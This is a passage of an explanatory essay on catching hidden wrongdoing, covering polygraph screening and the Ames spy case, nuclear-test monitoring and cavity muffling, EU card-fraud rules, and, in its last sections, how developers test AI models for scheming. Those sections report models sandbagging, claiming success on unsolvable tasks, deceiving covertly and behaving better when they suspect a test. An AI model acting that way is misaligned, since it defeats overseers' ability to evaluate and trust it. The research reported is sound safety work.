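The Pentagon still uses the polygraph. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that investigators tested them in 2026 while looking for leaks to journalists. O'Neill, who spent 27 years with the CIA, writes in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that he is wary of how certain the tests can appear. The base rate of guilt is higher in a leak hunt than in general screening, and the examiner can ask about a particular disclosure. But if exactly one of the 50 were guilty, the sensitive threshold would have an 80% chance of catching that person and would also flag about eight innocent colleagues, so anyone who failed would still probably be innocent.

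AI might improve the readings, but the Pentagon's plans are unclear. Declassified slides described tools to analyse text, voices and faces for signs of untrustworthiness (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). The agency responsible for security clearances now says its polygraph research includes no generative AI, facial analysis or vocal analysis. It did not address the slides' models for detecting deceptive patterns in language.

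### How Aldrich Ames passed

Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years and spied for Moscow during the last nine. He sold his first secrets in 1985, when he was head of counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations and part of his job was to notice when an operation had been betrayed. That June he gave the KGB, the Soviet security service, documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), ten of the agents he betrayed were executed.

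Ames took a routine polygraph in May 1986 and reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on Soviet matters, was about to move to Rome and worried that someone might approach him there. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. In April 1991 he reacted to a question about hidden contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test and marked it incomplete, and four days later he passed with a different examiner.

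The KGB had not trained Ames to beat the test. By his account, it advised him to relax, and he tried to be cooperative and calm. Several polygraph examiners later told the CIA's inspector general that the tests were invalid because their colleagues had been too friendly for Ames to fear being caught. This criticism has some merit, and when the FBI examined the 1986 charts in 1993, it also saw signs of deception that the CIA had not followed up. But a loyal officer with Ames's job might well have reacted to the same question for the reason he gave, and the examiner could not have told that officer from a spy by looking at the chart.

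Ames's spending eventually exposed him. In November 1989 a colleague who knew that Ames's wife did not come from a rich family reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year and had just paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The CIA had one investigator on the case, who soon left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work.

In 1991 the CIA and FBI finally listed everyone who had access to the betrayed operations. They marked 29 of the 198 people for priority attention, including Ames. In August 1992 the team obtained bank records and matched many of his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI then watched him, searched his rubbish and his house, and arrested him in February 1994.

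This was detection too, but it used evidence that Ames could not control by staying calm. It also depended on knowing who had access to what, which narrowed the search from a whole agency to 198 people. Investigators could have matched the meetings to the deposits years earlier, since records of the meetings and the first deposits existed by 1986.

The polygraph made things worse in the meantime. Ames said that passing in 1986 gave him confidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that his 1991 pass and a background check, whose warnings the CIA had largely ignored, persuaded investigators that he had "a clean bill of health". In 1988, the CIA began investigating an innocent colleague who had trouble passing routine polygraphs and also spent freely. The inquiry occupied the only investigator for a year. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still removed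 the officer from sensitive work.

### Controls that allow for an undetected spy

Agencies and banks also use procedural controls against insiders:

- **Need-to-know access** is least privilege applied to secrets, so a security clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to see them.
- **Separation of duties**, which GAO calls segregation of duties, means that a bank's traders should not settle or record their own trades.
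- **The two-person rule** requires two authorised people to be present for certain work on nuclear weapons, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other. In a US missile launch centre, the two officers' controls are too far apart for one person to operate them all.
- **Mandatory leave** keeps bank staff in sensitive jobs away from work, often for two weeks in a row, while someone else does the job. Many frauds need constant attention and come to light when the fraudster can't provide it.

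The two-person rule works well if disloyalty is rare and pairs are random. In the example with ten spies, one employee in 1,000 is a spy, but only about one pair in a million consists of two spies. Real pairs are less independent. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for the Soviet Union, recruited a friend, his brother and his son.

Evidence that these controls work is patchy. Nobody has detonated a US nuclear weapon without authority, but attempts would be so rare that the record can't show how much the two-person rule contributed. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has found, in its surveys of fraud cases, that typical losses are smaller at organisations with mandatory leave or job rotation, but those organisations may simply be better run. The insurance data on malware have the same problem.

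The Ames case provides some of the better evidence for need-to-know. In January 1986 the CIA sharply limited access to its new Soviet cases, and those cases then appeared to survive, although nobody yet knew who the spy was. Ames's move to Rome that summer may also have helped. In 1992, after the CIA had moved him to work on narcotics, he told his handlers that his lack of access frustrated him and that it had been easier "to simply hand over cables". However, because the new cases were surviving under the controls, some officials concluded that the problem had gone away, and the search for the spy lost urgency.

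The CIA neglected its procedures. It introduced random searches of people leaving its buildings in the late 1970s, then dropped them because they were inconvenient. Ames carried several pounds of secret messages out in plastic bags. Even after he came under suspicion, the CIA gave him a post with access to data on virtually every US double agent operation. In November 1993, while the FBI was already watching him, a computer upgrade let him copy secret files to disks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended bringing back the searches, keeping an automated record of each employee's access, and reviewing that access as soon as someone came under suspicion.

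Banks and the military have been just as careless. Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson run both trading and settlement at its Singapore futures business, even after a 1994 internal audit warned about the arrangement. He hid losses that destroyed the bank in 1995. In 2007, US Air Force crews skipped several required checks and mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. For about 36 hours, nobody applied the special rules for nuclear weapons because nobody knew the missiles were nuclear.

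### Deterrence and confessions

Defenders of polygraph screening can concede much of this and still argue that it is useful. Employees who expect a test may decide not to spy, unsuitable people may not apply, and some of those tested will confess. Ames himself said he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. The CIA dismissed another officer, Edward Lee Howard, in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a test. But Howard already knew about operations in Moscow, and he took revenge by betraying them to the KGB.

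The National Research Council accepted that screening probably has some of these benefits, but attributed them to what people believe about the machine. It found no evidence that a polygraph draws more confessions than an inert box the person believes is a polygraph. It also expected the benefits to fade as people learned how weak the test is. It worried most about security officials who trusted the test too much and relaxed other precautions.

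Some of this might carry over to an AI model. Retraining could frustrate a scheming model's goals, so the model could have a reason to behave if it expected to be caught. Developers can also test a model thousands of times without notice, far more often than the random polygraphs the Senate committee wanted for CIA staff. But a model's training data may well include published work on the detector's weaknesses, which makes a bluff hard to sustain. Deterrence would also do little when the model judged that nobody was checking.

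Confessions are harder to assess. A model may admit to something because the question seems to invite it, so an admission is useful mainly as a lead for developers to check against records of what the model did. Reading a model's internal activations may avoid some of the polygraph's problems, but researchers would still have to show that the signal they find is specific to deception.

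## Nuclear test monitoring: detection anchored in physics

An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy in a small fraction of a second and shakes the surrounding rock, sending out waves that can travel thousands of kilometres to instruments the testing state doesn't control. The forbidden act itself produces the signal, so a state can try to weaken the signal but can't test without producing it. Aldrich Ames, by contrast, passed his polygraph tests partly by staying calm.

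The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. By February 2026, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that monitors for tests. The treaty is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. The monitoring network has nevertheless been running for years.

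### Four kinds of sensor

The network will have 337 facilities when it is complete, and the CTBTO had certified 307 of them by February 2026. Sixteen of the 337 are laboratories, and the rest are four kinds of stations.

| Type | Stations planned | What they record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground | Chemical and nuclear explosions look alike |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | Land can block the sound |
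| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | Winds affect how far the sound carries |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and xenon gas at 40 stations | The gas may stay underground or blow past the stations |

Every known test since 1980 has been underground, so monitoring relies mainly on seismic stations. They can show that something exploded, but they may not show whether it was nuclear. Radionuclide stations can show this by detecting radioactive forms of xenon, which a nuclear explosion produces and which are hard to contain because xenon reacts with almost nothing. Reactors and producers of medical isotopes release these forms too, but in different proportions. Analysts can then use weather models to trace the gas back and check whether it could have come from the place and time that the seismologists identified.

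The National Research Council, which reviewed the polygraph in 2003, published the main public assessment of this system, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The Council estimated that xenon may be detectable beyond the test site after at least half of underground tests of about one kiloton or more. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) It also reported that medical isotope production and similar sources caused a few false alarms each year at the network's highest radionuclide alert level, and that the data centre sometimes had to shut down its automatic infrasound system because it produced too many false alarms.

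Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor the world's oceans because a layer of deep water carries sound very far. In most of the open ocean, they can detect an explosion of less than one ton. Two of the stations were not working in 2010, but CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reports that the network has now reached full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

The four types fail for different reasons. A wind that carries xenon away from a station has no effect on seismic waves, for example.

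### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, according to the National Research Council, and about ten times as many exceed magnitude 3. At that rate, roughly 92,000 events above magnitude 4 occurred between 2006 and 2017, and only six were known nuclear tests. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless events would have raised about 920 false alarms, or about one every five days. Nearly all its alarms would have been false, but experts could have examined each one, and a false alarm would not have put an innocent person's career at risk.

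Analysts first compare the arrival times of the waves at several stations to work out the event's location and depth. An event more than about 10 kilometres down is unlikely to be an explosion.

They then compare different kinds of wave. P-waves push and pull the ground along their direction of travel and arrive first. S-waves shake it from side to side and travel about 60% as fast. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, which produces strong P-waves. In a typical earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S-waves and strong waves along the Earth's surface. So if an explosion and a shallow earthquake have equally strong P-waves, the earthquake will have larger surface waves. In small events the surface waves may be too faint to measure, so analysts rely instead on high-frequency P- and S-waves recorded within about 1,600 kilometres.

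Seismologists can check these methods against many known cases, because the nuclear powers carried out many tests before the treaty and earthquakes happen every day. Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues (2004), in *Lop Nor Revisited*, precisely located 19 underground explosions at Lop Nur, China's test site. When a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near the site in February 2022, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared its waves with those from the region's past tests and earthquakes and found that it looked more like the earthquakes.

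### How small a test the network can detect

For small explosions in hard rock that carries seismic waves well, as at Lop Nur and in North Korea, the National Research Council relates magnitude to yield, *Y*, in kilotons:

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀ *Y*

In 2007 the main seismic stations had a 90% chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4 in Asia, Europe or North Africa, which corresponds to a yield of about 90 tons. For the whole world the figure was magnitude 3.8, or about 220 tons in rock that carries waves well and 560 tons in rock that carries them poorly. Identifying an event as consistent with a nuclear test can take a stronger signal than detecting it, and the CTBTO now gives a threshold of about 500 tons for identification.

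The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, according to the CTBTO. The first yielded less than a kiloton and took place when the network was far from complete. Radionuclide detection was less consistent. A Canadian station picked up xenon after the 2006 test, but no station in the network found any after the 2009 test, and xenon from the 2013 test took about 55 days to reach a station in Japan.

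The monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, which is a good record, but North Korea wanted the world to know about the tests and announced them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a state tried to hide.

A Soviet explosion of about a third of a kiloton, in a Ukrainian mine in 1979, is a little more informative because one analyst had cited it as an example of successful evasion. After *The New York Times* reported it in 1992, seismologists found a magnitude 3.3 signal in old recordings from Norway. But they knew what day to search, and monitors normally don't have that information.

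### Muffling a test in a cavity

The National Research Council thought only two ways of hiding a test deserved serious discussion, apart from keeping it below the detection threshold. A state could try to disguise the test as mine blasting, or it could set off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The second method, called decoupling, weakens the seismic waves because less of the energy goes into the rock.

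A cavity weakened the signal from a 0.38-kiloton US test in 1966 about 70-fold. The seismologists who advised the National Research Council called it "doubly false" to conclude from this, as some people have, that a 70-kiloton bomb could pass for a one-kiloton bomb and escape detection. No cavity could fully muffle such a large explosion, and the network would detect a one-kiloton signal anyway. When the Soviet Union muffled a test of 8 to 10 kilotons in 1976, the signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker than normal, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that a Soviet cavity test, apparently the same one, went unseen abroad, which is hard to reconcile with those recordings.

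Most of the evidence comes from these two tests, so nobody can be very sure how well muffling would work in other conditions. This is also a problem for a state trying to hide a test. Computer models that matched the American result predicted a 50- to 65-fold reduction for the Soviet test, and a government that had relied on them would have been caught.

Muffling an explosion in a cavity is also expensive and hard to conceal. A state would have to excavate a very large space, remove the material and keep everyone involved quiet, while satellites might spot the construction or movement of the ground above. Radioactive gas is also more likely to leak, because a muffled explosion doesn't melt the surrounding rock as an ordinary underground one does. A state that weakens the seismic signal may therefore strengthen the radionuclide signal. If the bomb were more powerful than planned, the cavity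 would also muffle it less. The seismologists concluded that the countries of most concern to the United States could not credibly hide tests of 1 to 10 kilotons in this way.

On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel, mainly to improve the detection of muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). It recorded the result with seismometers, infrasound sensors, gas samplers and other instruments. Experiments like this are meant to fill the gap in the evidence by providing ground truth, although a chemical explosion is an imperfect stand-in for a nuclear one.

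### A disputed event in 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out nuclear tests, including a muffled one on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO responded that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged 2020 test.

US officials then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, about 450 miles away, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion. ThePrint reported that the station belongs to the CTBTO's own network. The CTBTO confirmed that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said they were too weak to determine the cause with confidence from its data alone.

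Ben Dando, head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told Brumfiel that the ratios of the different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could not rule out a natural event. He estimated the yield at perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if the explosion took place in a cavity. The National Research Council's formula gives about 20 tons for magnitude 2.75. Its seismologists thought monitors should assume that a cavity in hard rock weakens the signal at most 40-fold. If the signal had been weakened that much, the true yield would have been about 800 tons.

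The base-rate problem recurs at this size. When Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data for the region, he found 30 weak events, 20 of them within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining or other industry. He did not examine the disputed event. He also estimated that the network's routine bulletin for the area misses some events below about magnitude 4.

There is also less ground truth. Ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to a column published by RCTWG (2026), a tsunami working group in California. Even the smallest would have produced waves about 140 times larger than those from the 2020 event.

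Satellite images did not settle the question. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of one part of the site taken in March 2020 with pictures taken three days after the event, and saw no significant changes. They note that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace.

China denies the accusation. Its ambassador in Vienna cited the CTBTO's first statement in its defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the monitoring network can't reliably identify tests this small, so it can't rule out that China carried one out. The United States may have further evidence, though Yeaw declined to say whether it does. The accusation is possible but unproven on the public evidence.

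### What a small missed test is worth

The 500-ton threshold is roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. A state that wanted to develop a powerful new weapon would probably need several larger tests. If the network had a 50% chance of missing each test and the misses were independent, the chance of missing five in a row would be about 3%. Repetition gives much less protection if every test is well below the threshold, because the network may miss them all.

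Small tests can still be useful. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might want to make its warheads safer against accidents or develop smaller ones. China has also carried out far fewer tests than the United States, so it could learn more from each new one. Even so, Rodgers and Bermudez propose that if the United States insists on testing, the nuclear powers could agree to allow monitored tests below about 500 tons. A small secret test would help a state that already has hundreds of warheads somewhat, but it would hurt that state's rivals much less than missing one fraudulent $25 million transfer hurts a company.

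The treaty also provides for cases that the sensors can't settle. Once it is in force, members will be able to demand clarification from one another, and 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council will be able to approve an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Inspections would still involve detection, since the inspectors would be looking for evidence, but the duty to admit them is a procedural control that applies to every member, whether or not it is honest.

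Until then the CTBTO can't pursue the American claim any further, and the delay makes the event harder to investigate, as VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, points out. Inspectors would look for radioactive xenon and for argon-37, a gas that forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. Half of the remaining argon-37 decays every 35 days, so practically none from June 2020 could be left. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the United States, Russia and China arrange visits to one another's test sites, which they could do without waiting for the treaty.

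## Card payments: a legal rule for when detection is enough

A bank that lets a fraudulent card payment through usually finds out, because the cardholder notices a strange charge and disputes it. Many disputes arrive within weeks, so banks can count their misses much sooner than spy agencies can. European law makes use of this by letting a bank or other payment provider rely on detection for smaller online payments as long as its fraud rate stays below a fixed limit. If the rate stays above the limit, the provider has to go back to a procedural control.

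Fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) in 2024, or 2 cents per €1,000, according to the European Banking Authority, EBA (2025). That amounted to €4.2 billion, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. In the first half of 2023, card fraud was 0.031% of value, against 0.001% for credit transfers, which move money directly between accounts, as The Paypers reported. Total fraud losses are still higher for transfers because far more money moves through them. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* gives losses of €2.2 billion for transfers and €1.3 billion for cards.

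Newer national figures show no clear trend. Austria's central bank, OeNB (2026), counted €50.8 million of payment fraud in the first half of 2026, less than in the previous six months but more than in the first half of 2025. In Ireland, fraud rose by more than a quarter in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

### How a bank scores a payment

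The bank that issued a card has to decide almost immediately whether to approve a payment. Its software estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent and gives it a fraud score. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lists what a provider must consider if it wants to skip other checks based on this score. The list includes the customer's past spending, any departure from their normal pattern, and in some cases the locations of the payer and payee. Providers must also look for stolen credentials, signs of malware and known fraud methods.

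A simplified calculation shows how such signs combine. According to The Paypers, 0.015% of card payments were fraudulent in the first half of 2023, or about 150 in every million. Suppose fraudsters are 20 times as likely as honest customers to pay from a device the bank has never seen, and 10 times as likely to have the goods sent to a new address. If the two signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of fraud by 200, raising its probability from 0.015% to about 3%. Even with both signs, the payment is about 97% likely to be genuine. Refusing it would probably annoy an honest customer, while asking the customer to confirm it on their phone takes a few seconds.

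Real fraud detection systems learn which combinations of signs matter from millions of past payments, with disputed charges as the ground truth. Customers have good reason to report fraud because they usually get their money back. A Polish bank refused to refund a customer after a fraudster obtained her login details through a fake website and transferred about €700. In October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent (Court of Justice of the EU, *Payment services*, 2026). The bank can try to recover the money later, but it has to prove the negligence. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities.

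Disputes are an imperfect measure of fraud because some customers dispute purchases they really made, which the industry calls "friendly fraud". *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* (Adams, 2026) reports a warning from the Dutch payment processor Adyen that the threat is moving towards such hard-to-spot cases and towards AI, even though payments crime has declined overall. As with spam, false alarms are harder to count than misses, because a customer whose payment the bank wrongly refuses may simply use another card.

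### What chip cards changed

Better scoring was not the main reason copying cards for use in shops became much harder. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who runs a card through a hidden reader can make a working copy. The shop's terminal can't distinguish the copy from the original, so the bank has to look for unusual spending.

A card's chip contains a secret key that never leaves it. For each payment, the terminal sends the chip the amount and a fresh random number, and the chip uses its key to calculate a code from them. The bank repeats the calculation and approves the payment only if the codes match. The chip is a procedural control because a criminal who records the exchange gets a code that is useless for any other payment.

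Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at US shops that had adopted chip terminals fell by 76% between December 2015 and December 2017. Britain had switched about a decade earlier, with slower results. British cards kept a magnetic stripe for use abroad, so criminals copied the stripe and used the copies in countries without chip terminals. According to the British card industry's figures, counterfeit losses rose to about £170 million in 2008 and did not drop below £50 million until 2010.

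Meanwhile, fraud grew in purchases made online, by phone or by post, where the chip offers no protection because the buyer only has to give the number printed on the card. British losses from these purchases roughly doubled, from about £150 million in 2004 to £330 million in 2008, though some of this increase would have happened anyway because online shopping was growing quickly.

### The European switching rule

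In Europe, the procedural control for online payments is strong customer authentication, which Regulation 2018/389 has governed since September 2019. By default, customers must confirm an electronic payment with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the provider must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee. A thief with only the card number can't produce the code, and one who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

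Authentication inconveniences honest customers, so the regulation allows exemptions. Some limit the possible loss without any detection. For example, a shopper can make contactless payments of up to €50 each without authentication, but has to authenticate again after €150 in total or five payments in a row, depending on which limit the provider applies. A thief with a stolen card can spend only a modest amount before having to authenticate.

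The exemption for "transaction risk analysis" relies on detection. A provider can use it for a remote payment, such as an online purchase, if its analysis finds no warning signs and its fraud rate is no higher than the limit for payments of that amount.

| Amount of the payment | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
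| Up to €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Payments above €500 don't qualify. For cards, between €100 and €500, the limit on the fraud rate falls much faster than the payment amount rises. If a provider's fraud rate were exactly at the limit for payments of every size, the average loss would be 13 cents on a €100 card payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment.

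The provider calculates its fraud rate over 90 days, separately for cards and transfers:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments

Both values include payments that customers authenticated, and the top one includes fraud even if the provider later recovered the money.

Suppose a provider handles €100 million of remote card payments in a quarter and €50,000 of that is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt payments of up to €250. It would have to reduce fraud to €10,000 to exempt payments of up to €500. If fraud rose to €80,000 in the next quarter, the provider would exceed the 0.06% limit and would have to tell its regulator immediately how it planned to fix the problem. After two consecutive quarters over the limit, it would have to stop exempting payments between €100 and €250, though it could still exempt those below €100. It could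 resume after one quarter within the limit, once it had given the regulator evidence of this.

Auditors must check the provider's scoring model and reported fraud rates at least once a year. An independent external auditor has to do this in the first year and at least every three years after that.

This rule is useful partly because it depends on how much money fraudsters take, not on the detector's performance on a benchmark. If fraudsters learn to evade the scoring and fraud rises far enough, the provider loses the exemption even if nobody knows how they are evading it.

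The rule is slow, however, because a provider can be over the limit for almost six months before it has to stop. A weak detector can also go unnoticed, because the limit applies to the overall fraud rate. If a provider exempts a fifth of its card payments by value, and these have a fraud rate of 0.25%, it still meets the 0.06% limit as long as the rate on the rest is no more than 0.0125%. A regulator could discover this by asking for the provider's records, since the European Commission requires separate figures for each exemption.

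### Fraud with and without authentication

The exemption is widely used for remote card payments, particularly in larger countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). The joint fraud report by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB), covering 2022 to 2024, therefore allows comparison of payments with and without strong authentication.

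Authenticated card payments are much less prone to fraud than unauthenticated ones, according to Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Authenticated credit transfers, however, can have a higher fraud rate than those made without authentication. The report's likely explanation, according to Payment Expert (2025), is that providers apply authentication more consistently to risky or large transfers.

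Comparing the fraud rates of exempted and authenticated payments can be misleading, because the exempted payments are the safest ones. Suppose a provider exempts the safest 900,000 of its million payments and authenticates the other 100,000. If 45 of the exempted payments turn out to be fraudulent, their fraud rate is 0.005%. If 100 of the authenticated payments are fraud attempts and authentication stops 90 of them, the remaining ten give a fraud rate of 0.01%, twice that of the exempted payments.

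The difference in fraud rates between authenticated and unauthenticated card payments can't show how much authentication itself reduces fraud. The unauthenticated payments include ones that a provider judged safe, but also some to sellers outside Europe, whose banks don't have to support strong authentication. A provider could measure the effect by authenticating a random sample of the payments it would normally exempt.

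Cyprus Mail reports extremely low fraud rates for another exemption, secure corporate payment systems. Rates were higher for some transfers to payees whom customers had listed as trusted and for some transfers between a customer's own accounts.

### When the real customer pays the fraudster

Authentication offers little protection if a fraudster persuades the real customer to make the payment. The fraudster may pose as the customer's bank and warn that their savings are in danger, or impersonate their boss on a call. The customer then enters the right password and approves the right amount. As Payment Expert notes, authentication on its own can confirm only who is making the payment.

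This kind of fraud is growing, and the EBA says it will require new countermeasures. It is also harder to score, because the payment comes from the customer's usual device and often from their usual location. Confirmation that a payment was fraudulent may come late, because someone who has put money into a fake investment may believe in it for months.

Victims are also less likely to get their money back. The Polish customer was entitled to an immediate refund because the fraudster made the €700 transfer himself. That rule would not have applied if he had talked her into sending the money. In Ireland, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to all kinds of payment fraud in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

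### What the new EU rules would change

The EU is replacing its payment rules, partly to deal with this problem. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), combines procedural controls with more detection. Customers could set spending limits. If they remotely raised a limit or activated a banking app, the change would take effect only after four hours. Customers could opt out of this delay, but opting out would also take four hours, so a fraudster couldn't talk a victim through it during a short call. For all credit transfers, providers would also have to check that the payee's name matched the account.

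The payer's provider would have to screen each payment before sending it, and the payee's provider would have to screen it before releasing the money. A provider that failed to screen a payment would be liable for the customer's loss. Consumers could also claim a refund if a fraudster impersonated their bank through the bank's own communication channels, provided they reported the fraud promptly to the bank and the police and had not been grossly negligent. This refund would not be available to someone who paid a fraudster posing as their boss or a supplier.

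The text's rules on unauthorised payments are less favourable to customers than the October court ruling. A bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence could investigate for up to 15 business days before deciding whether to refund the customer.

Strong authentication would remain the default, but providers could still skip it based on risk analysis. A seller's provider that used an exemption would have to cover any resulting loss to the payer's provider, which would give it a reason to stop using a failing detector before two quarters had passed. The Council of the EU leaves the detailed conditions to new standards that the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force. These could set different thresholds for consumers and businesses, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR*, so the present fraud limits may change.

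The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported a few days later that the European Parliament still had to vote. Most of the new regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so the limits in Regulation 2018/389 will probably remain in use until at least late 2028.

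## Judging AI models by their behaviour and written reasoning

AI developers can't rely on complaints to reveal deception they have missed, the way banks do with card fraud, because a deceived user may never notice. They therefore have to look for scheming themselves, mostly by putting a model in situations where it could gain from deception and watching what it does, or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts.

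Behavioural tests are informative only if a model behaves much the same in use as in tests. Reading the chain of thought works only if the text reflects what drives the model's actions.

### Tests in which deception would pay

In one such test, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) has to solve a programming problem that has no solution, and testers check whether it hands in work and claims success. In another, the model learns that developers won't release it if it scores high on a quiz, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging. OpenAI describes both tests in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), along with a third. In that test, the model privately answers a survey about possible upgrades to its powers, then sends a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-hungry.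 Testers can easily check whether the copy matches the original.

A false statement alone doesn't show strategic deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence for a food supplement. The model would say the same thing whether it lacked the facts, had learned in training to agree with whatever users seem to believe, or had a goal that the user's false belief would serve.

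One way to separate these explanations is to change the incentive and see whether the behaviour changes too. OpenAI did this with the quiz by adding a version in which a low score, instead of a high one, would block the model's release. As training went on, the model referred to the test more and more in its reasoning, but only in the version that rewarded sandbagging. Both versions told the model that it was in a test, so that alone can't explain the difference.

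Some tests find no deception. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to do some of the work.

The strength of a clean result depends partly on the number of tests. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of situations, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 tests and a *p* of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. A thousand clean tests are good evidence against a rate above 3 in 1,000, but they can't rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would misbehave about 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the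 tests resemble real use.

Existing tests also cover some kinds of deception much better than others. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks for misleading output of all kinds, and every one tested for made-up content. Only nine tested whether a model leaves out something important, and only three touched on true but misleading statements. A scheming model might well use such statements instead of made-up content, because a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with them.

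### Training a model not to scheme

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, tried to train models not to scheme. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception.

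The tests included 26 evaluations with more than 180 situations. Different researchers had built them independently of the training material, so the models could not pass by recognising situations they had practised on. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The training that produced this thirtyfold improvement only cut deception from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations chosen to resemble real ChatGPT use. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently, and it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the models could detect when they were being tested.

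The researchers tested this by editing the models' chains of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about a possible test, and less common when they added it. They also found that anti-scheming training had made the models more aware that they were being tested. Some of the thirtyfold drop may therefore have occurred because the models had become better at spotting tests, in which case the training would do less to prevent scheming in actual use. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from the outside as one that has learned to hide it.

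### Models that suspect a test

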